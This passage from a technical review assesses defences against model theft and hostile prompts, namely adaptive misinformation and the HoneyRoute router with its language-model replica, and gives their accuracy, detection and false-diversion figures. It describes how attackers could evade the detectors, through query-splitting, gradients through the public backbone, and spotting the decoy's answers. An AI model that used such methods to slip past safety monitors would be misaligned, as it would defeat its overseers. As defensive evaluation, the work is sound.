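In the flower result, however, accuracy for honest users fell by much more than 0.5%. The network was 98.2% accurate without a defence and about 91% accurate with either defence, a drop of about seven percentage points.

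Training on unrelated images also provides part of the protection, before the decoy gives any answers. On Fashion-MNIST, this training alone lowered the substitute's accuracy from 65.87% to 39.47%.

Kariyappa and Qureshi mention transfer attacks as a reason to prevent model theft, since a thief can use a stolen model to make adversarial examples. But they measure only the substitute's accuracy and never test whether adversarial examples made with it fool the protected model. A less accurate substitute may be less useful for such attacks, but their results don't show how much less.

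The defence also has no effect on an attacker who doesn't need to steal anything. Sitawarin and colleagues' attacker uses public models. Mahmood and colleagues' attacker already has the defender's training images, and the detector would treat these as ordinary queries.

### Recovering the true answers

In *QUEEN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested adaptive misinformation against several later attacks while evaluating their own defence. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for a thief who sends 50,000 natural images.

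| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | No defence | Adaptive misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute trained on the answers as given | 87.42% | 83.17% |
| Substitute trained on the top class only | 83.78% | 82.11% |
| Substitute trained after the partial Bayes attack | 87.42% | 86.93% |
| Protected model | 92.74% | 90.15% |

The defence lowered the accuracy of even the simplest attack by only about four points. It lowered the partial Bayes attack's accuracy by half a point and the protected model's by 2.6, so it harmed honest users more than it harmed the best-informed thief. Chen and colleagues set τ to 0.3 to limit the loss of accuracy, and a higher threshold might have hindered the thief more.

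Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *ModelGuard*, designed the partial Bayes attack for a thief who knows how the defence alters its answers. It works like this:

1. The thief takes many possible true answers and applies the defence's alteration to each.
2. They record every true answer next to its altered version in a table.
3. When the system returns an answer, they find the altered versions in the table that are close to it.
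4. They average the corresponding true answers and train the substitute on the result.

A complete table would be far too large, so the practical version includes only possibilities near each query's true answer. A real thief would have to estimate which possibilities those are, so the 86.93% figure may somewhat overstate how well the attack works. The 83.17% figure for the simplest attack doesn't depend on this shortcut.

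Some attempts to recover the answers fail. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes a smoothing attack that averages the answers to several altered copies of each image. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the attack produced a substitute model with only 62.27% accuracy, but it did little better against an undefended model (65.43%).

*FDINet* (2023) lists further attacks that adaptive misinformation doesn't cover, including some that use synthetic images and some that divide the queries among several accounts. The list is a classification, without test results for these cases. Dividing the queries should make no difference to adaptive misinformation, because its detector checks each query separately.

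### HoneyRoute and its replica

*HoneyRoute* (Jin, 2026) applies the same idea to language models. It deals with hostile prompts, such as requests for malicious code or attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules, rather than small perturbations of images. A prompt counts as hostile because of its content, so there is no perturbation budget. The results are therefore evidence about routing, not about robustness to the attacks in the earlier sections.

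The router has two parts. A fixed network with 0.8 billion parameters turns each request into a list of 1,024 numbers. Seven much smaller networks, called heads, each score those numbers for one type of attack. The router diverts the request if any head's score reaches that head's threshold. It also tracks the scores across a conversation, because an attacker can spread a hostile request over several harmless-looking messages.

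Jin tested two kinds of decoy. One is a program that gives prepared answers and can plant false credentials, which identify the attacker if the credentials reappear later. The other is a replica, a separate language model that records everything the attacker sends. It has 9 billion parameters and comes from the same family as the production model, which has 8 billion.

The system then turns the recorded exchanges into attacker profiles, which describe the kind of attack, what the attacker wanted and how they behaved. The defender uses the profiles as labels when retraining the router.

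### Detection and delay

The main test used 103 requests, of which 61 were hostile. The router caught 91.8% of the hostile requests, and 90.3% of the requests it diverted were hostile. These rates imply that it caught 56 hostile requests and wrongly diverted 6 of the 42 honest ones (14.3%).

That conflicts with Jin's claim of no false diversions when the router catches 95% of attacks. Catching more than 91.8% would require a lower threshold, which would divert at least as many honest requests. The claim may refer to each head's performance on its own type of attack, where Jin reports perfect separation.

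The router adds a median delay of 38 milliseconds. A large language model used as a guard made no mistakes on the same 103 requests but took 14.8 seconds for each. Llama Guard 4, a public guard model with 12 billion parameters, came much closer to the router's speed, at 68 milliseconds. It caught 88.5% of the hostile requests and flagged no honest ones.

A larger test had 1,103 requests, including 600 attacks. The router caught 98.0% of the attacks, but only 82.0% of the requests it diverted were attacks, which implies that it also diverted about 129 honest requests. The stated number of honest requests is 520, but subtraction gives 503. With either number, the router wrongly diverted about 25% of them. Technical questions in Chinese accounted for 43 of the wrongly diverted requests. Llama Guard 4 caught 92.2% of the same attacks, and its false-positive rate works out at about 3.7%.

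Jin also sent 150 flooding requests, meant to use up the system's capacity, together with 100 honest ones. The router diverted all the flooding requests and 7 of the honest ones. The production model processed 97.8% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a language model handles) than it did without the router. The router therefore shielded the production model, but the figure leaves out the replica's work. If a replica of similar size answers the diverted requests, much of the saving is only work moved to the replica.

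### Attacking the detector

Adaptive misinformation detects suspicious queries using only the protected model's own confidence, which attackers can raise. An attack such as PGD often produces an image that the model mislabels with high confidence, and the detector would treat it as an ordinary query. A model thief could also alter queries until their current substitute model was confident about them, in the hope that the protected model would be too.

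In the preprint of their paper, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) accept that a thief with unlimited queries could copy the whole system, including the defence. They argue, however, that a thief without suitable images would get few true answers and need many more queries. Tang and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that attackers' queries differ from honest ones at all.

Jin tested evasion by having a language model reword hostile requests, using the router's score as a guide. Only 1 of 40 requests scored below the threshold. In another test, a language model wrote conversations meant to hide their purpose by varying how quickly they became hostile. The router flagged 42 of the 43 conversations.

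These tests are reasonable for an attacker who rewords requests by trial and error, but they are much weaker than the optimised attacks that broke the trapdoor and outlier-class detectors. Jin says the work doesn't cover attackers who have the router's gradient or who estimate its threshold through repeated queries. This gap matters because the fixed part of the router is a publicly released model, so an attacker can compute gradients through it and would have to imitate only the small heads.

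The router caught all 496 prompts from a public collection of attacks on language models, including some that contain text found by optimisation. But the people who made the prompts were trying to fool language models, not this router.

*Let Them Steal* also proposes Knowledge Trap, a detector-based defence against the theft of language models. The detector adds points for long queries, for words such as "define" and "explain", and for the length of the session. Once the score passes 0.6, the system adds references to true but useless facts to its answers, intended to make the thief waste queries on them. On average, this lowered the agreement between the stolen model and the original by 6.2%.

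With the published settings, every query starts with a score of 0.2, and its wording and length can add at most 0.3. To set off the defence, the session must add more than 0.1, which it does only after the thief has sent a seventh of their total queries in that session. A thief with 1,000 queries could avoid this by splitting them into eight sessions of 125. *Let Them Steal* acknowledges that splitting queries between sessions can delay detection.

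### Telling the decoy from the real model

An attacker who knows which model answered can discard the decoy's answers, or keep changing a query until the real model responds. In adaptive misinformation, the protected model answers only when it is confident, so a low top probability suggests that the decoy answered. Kariyappa and Qureshi propose adjusting the two models' probabilities until their confidence looks the same, but they report no test of this.

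Matching the confidence would not hide wrong answers. A thief can label a few unusual images by hand, submit them, and see whether the system gets them wrong more often than a good classifier would. The thief can also look for the sharp switch. If a small change to an image makes the answer jump to an unrelated class, the query has probably crossed the detector's threshold.

The decoy's errors can reveal information about the true class, because it is trained to avoid that class. With only two classes, a reliably wrong answer identifies the right one. The errors reveal less when there are more classes, and the decoy may be less reliably wrong on images unlike its training data.

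HoneyRoute's replica is much harder to recognise. Jin sent 300 honest requests to both the replica and the original model, and asked another language model to judge whether their answers meant the same thing. The judge found that they did in 92.9% of the 284 cases it could assess, and a judge from a different model family gave the same estimate. Agreement was only 7.6% for a decoy that attached a false credential to every answer, but rose to 88.9% when the decoy added credentials only when answering suspicious requests and worded them naturally.

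The test doesn't measure how closely the replica's answers to hostile requests resemble the production model's, and those are the answers an attacker would see. If each answer independently had a 7.1% chance of differing, an attacker who could compare ten pairs of answers would have about a 52% chance of finding at least one difference. They could try to get such pairs by sending similar requests that fall on either side of the router's threshold. One difference would be weak evidence of a second model, since language models often vary their answers, but a consistent pattern would be stronger evidence.

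A more faithful replica also gives less protection. If the production model would answer a dangerous request, a perfect replica would answer it too. The defender would still have a record of the exchange and would have reduced the load on the production model. Jin measures how often the router diverts hostile requests, but not whether the replica's answers to them are harmless.

Adaptive misinformation, by contrast, gives wrong answers that are useless to someone trying to steal the model but easier to notice. Honest users whom the detector misjudges also get wrong answers.

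### One hostile request in a thousand

More than half the requests in Jin's main test were hostile, so most diversions were correct. In a public service, hostile requests may be rare. If π is the share of requests that are hostile, r the share of those that the router catches and f the share of honest requests that it diverts, the share of diverted requests that are really hostile is

r · π / ( r · π + f · (1 − π) )

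Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are hostile. At the rates in the main test, the router diverts about 92 of them, along with about 14,300 of the 99,900 honest requests. Only about one in 156 diverted requests is hostile.

The table repeats the calculation with the other reported rates. The row for the conversation test counts conversations instead of requests, because Jin set the thresholds on some conversations and tested them on 60 new ones, 35 hostile and 25 honest.

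| Source of the rates | Hostile caught | Honest diverted or flagged | Hostile, per 100,000 | Honest, per 100,000 | Share hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoneyRoute, main test | 91.8% | 14.3% | 92 | 14,300 | 0.6% |
| HoneyRoute, flooding test | 100% | 7% | 100 | 7,000 | 1.4% |
| HoneyRoute, larger test | 98.0% | about 25% | 98 | 25,000 | 0.4% |
| HoneyRoute, conversation test | 100% | 8% | 100 | 8,000 | 1.2% |
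| Llama Guard 4, larger test | 92.2% | about 3.7% | 92 | 3,700 | 2.4% |

The main test included only 42 honest requests, so the true rate of false diversions could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 28%. Even if the router had diverted none of the 42, the true rate could still be nearly 7%. For half of the diverted requests to be hostile, the router could divert no more than about one honest request in 1,100. Showing that it met this standard would take a test with thousands of honest requests.

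The share of diverted requests that are hostile depends heavily on how common attacks are. In Jin's production data, 645 of 710 requests were honest. If the other 65 were hostile, the attack rate was about 9%, and at that rate about 39% of diverted requests would be hostile. A service that attracts many attackers could therefore benefit more from the router than an ordinary public one.

Diverting an honest request by mistake is also less serious when the replica is good. If 14.3% of honest requests go to the replica and 7.1% of its answers differ in meaning, about 1% of honest requests get a different answer, though not necessarily a worse one. All the honest users sent to the replica would still have their exchanges recorded as an attacker's.

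Kariyappa and Qureshi report the loss of accuracy from adaptive misinformation but not its false-diversion rate. In every 100,000 queries, a loss of half a percentage point would give honest users about 500 extra wrong answers, while thieves would get at most 100 spoiled answers. At the setting used for the flower example, honest users would get about 7,000 extra wrong answers.

HoneyRoute might make fewer false diversions if it diverted only requests that both the router and Llama Guard 4 flagged. It would still catch 91.5% of attacks in the larger test, because the two missed 51 of the 600 between them. Jin doesn't report how many honest requests both flagged, so the benefit is unknown.

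False diversions are especially harmful when the defender learns from captured exchanges, as HoneyRoute proposes. If more than 99% of those exchanges come from honest users, labelling them all as attacks will train the router to divert more honest requests, so someone would have to check the exchanges first.

Jin's evidence for this learning process comes from correcting false alarms. The router had diverted 9 of 30 legitimate questions about computer security. Jin trained a small additional network on 37 other legitimate questions and 40 attacks. False diversions fell to 1 in 30, and the share of attacks caught did not fall. Jin simulated the feedback process with selected examples. The router had already caught all the attacks in the public collection, so Jin could not measure whether captured exchanges help it recognise a new kind of attack.
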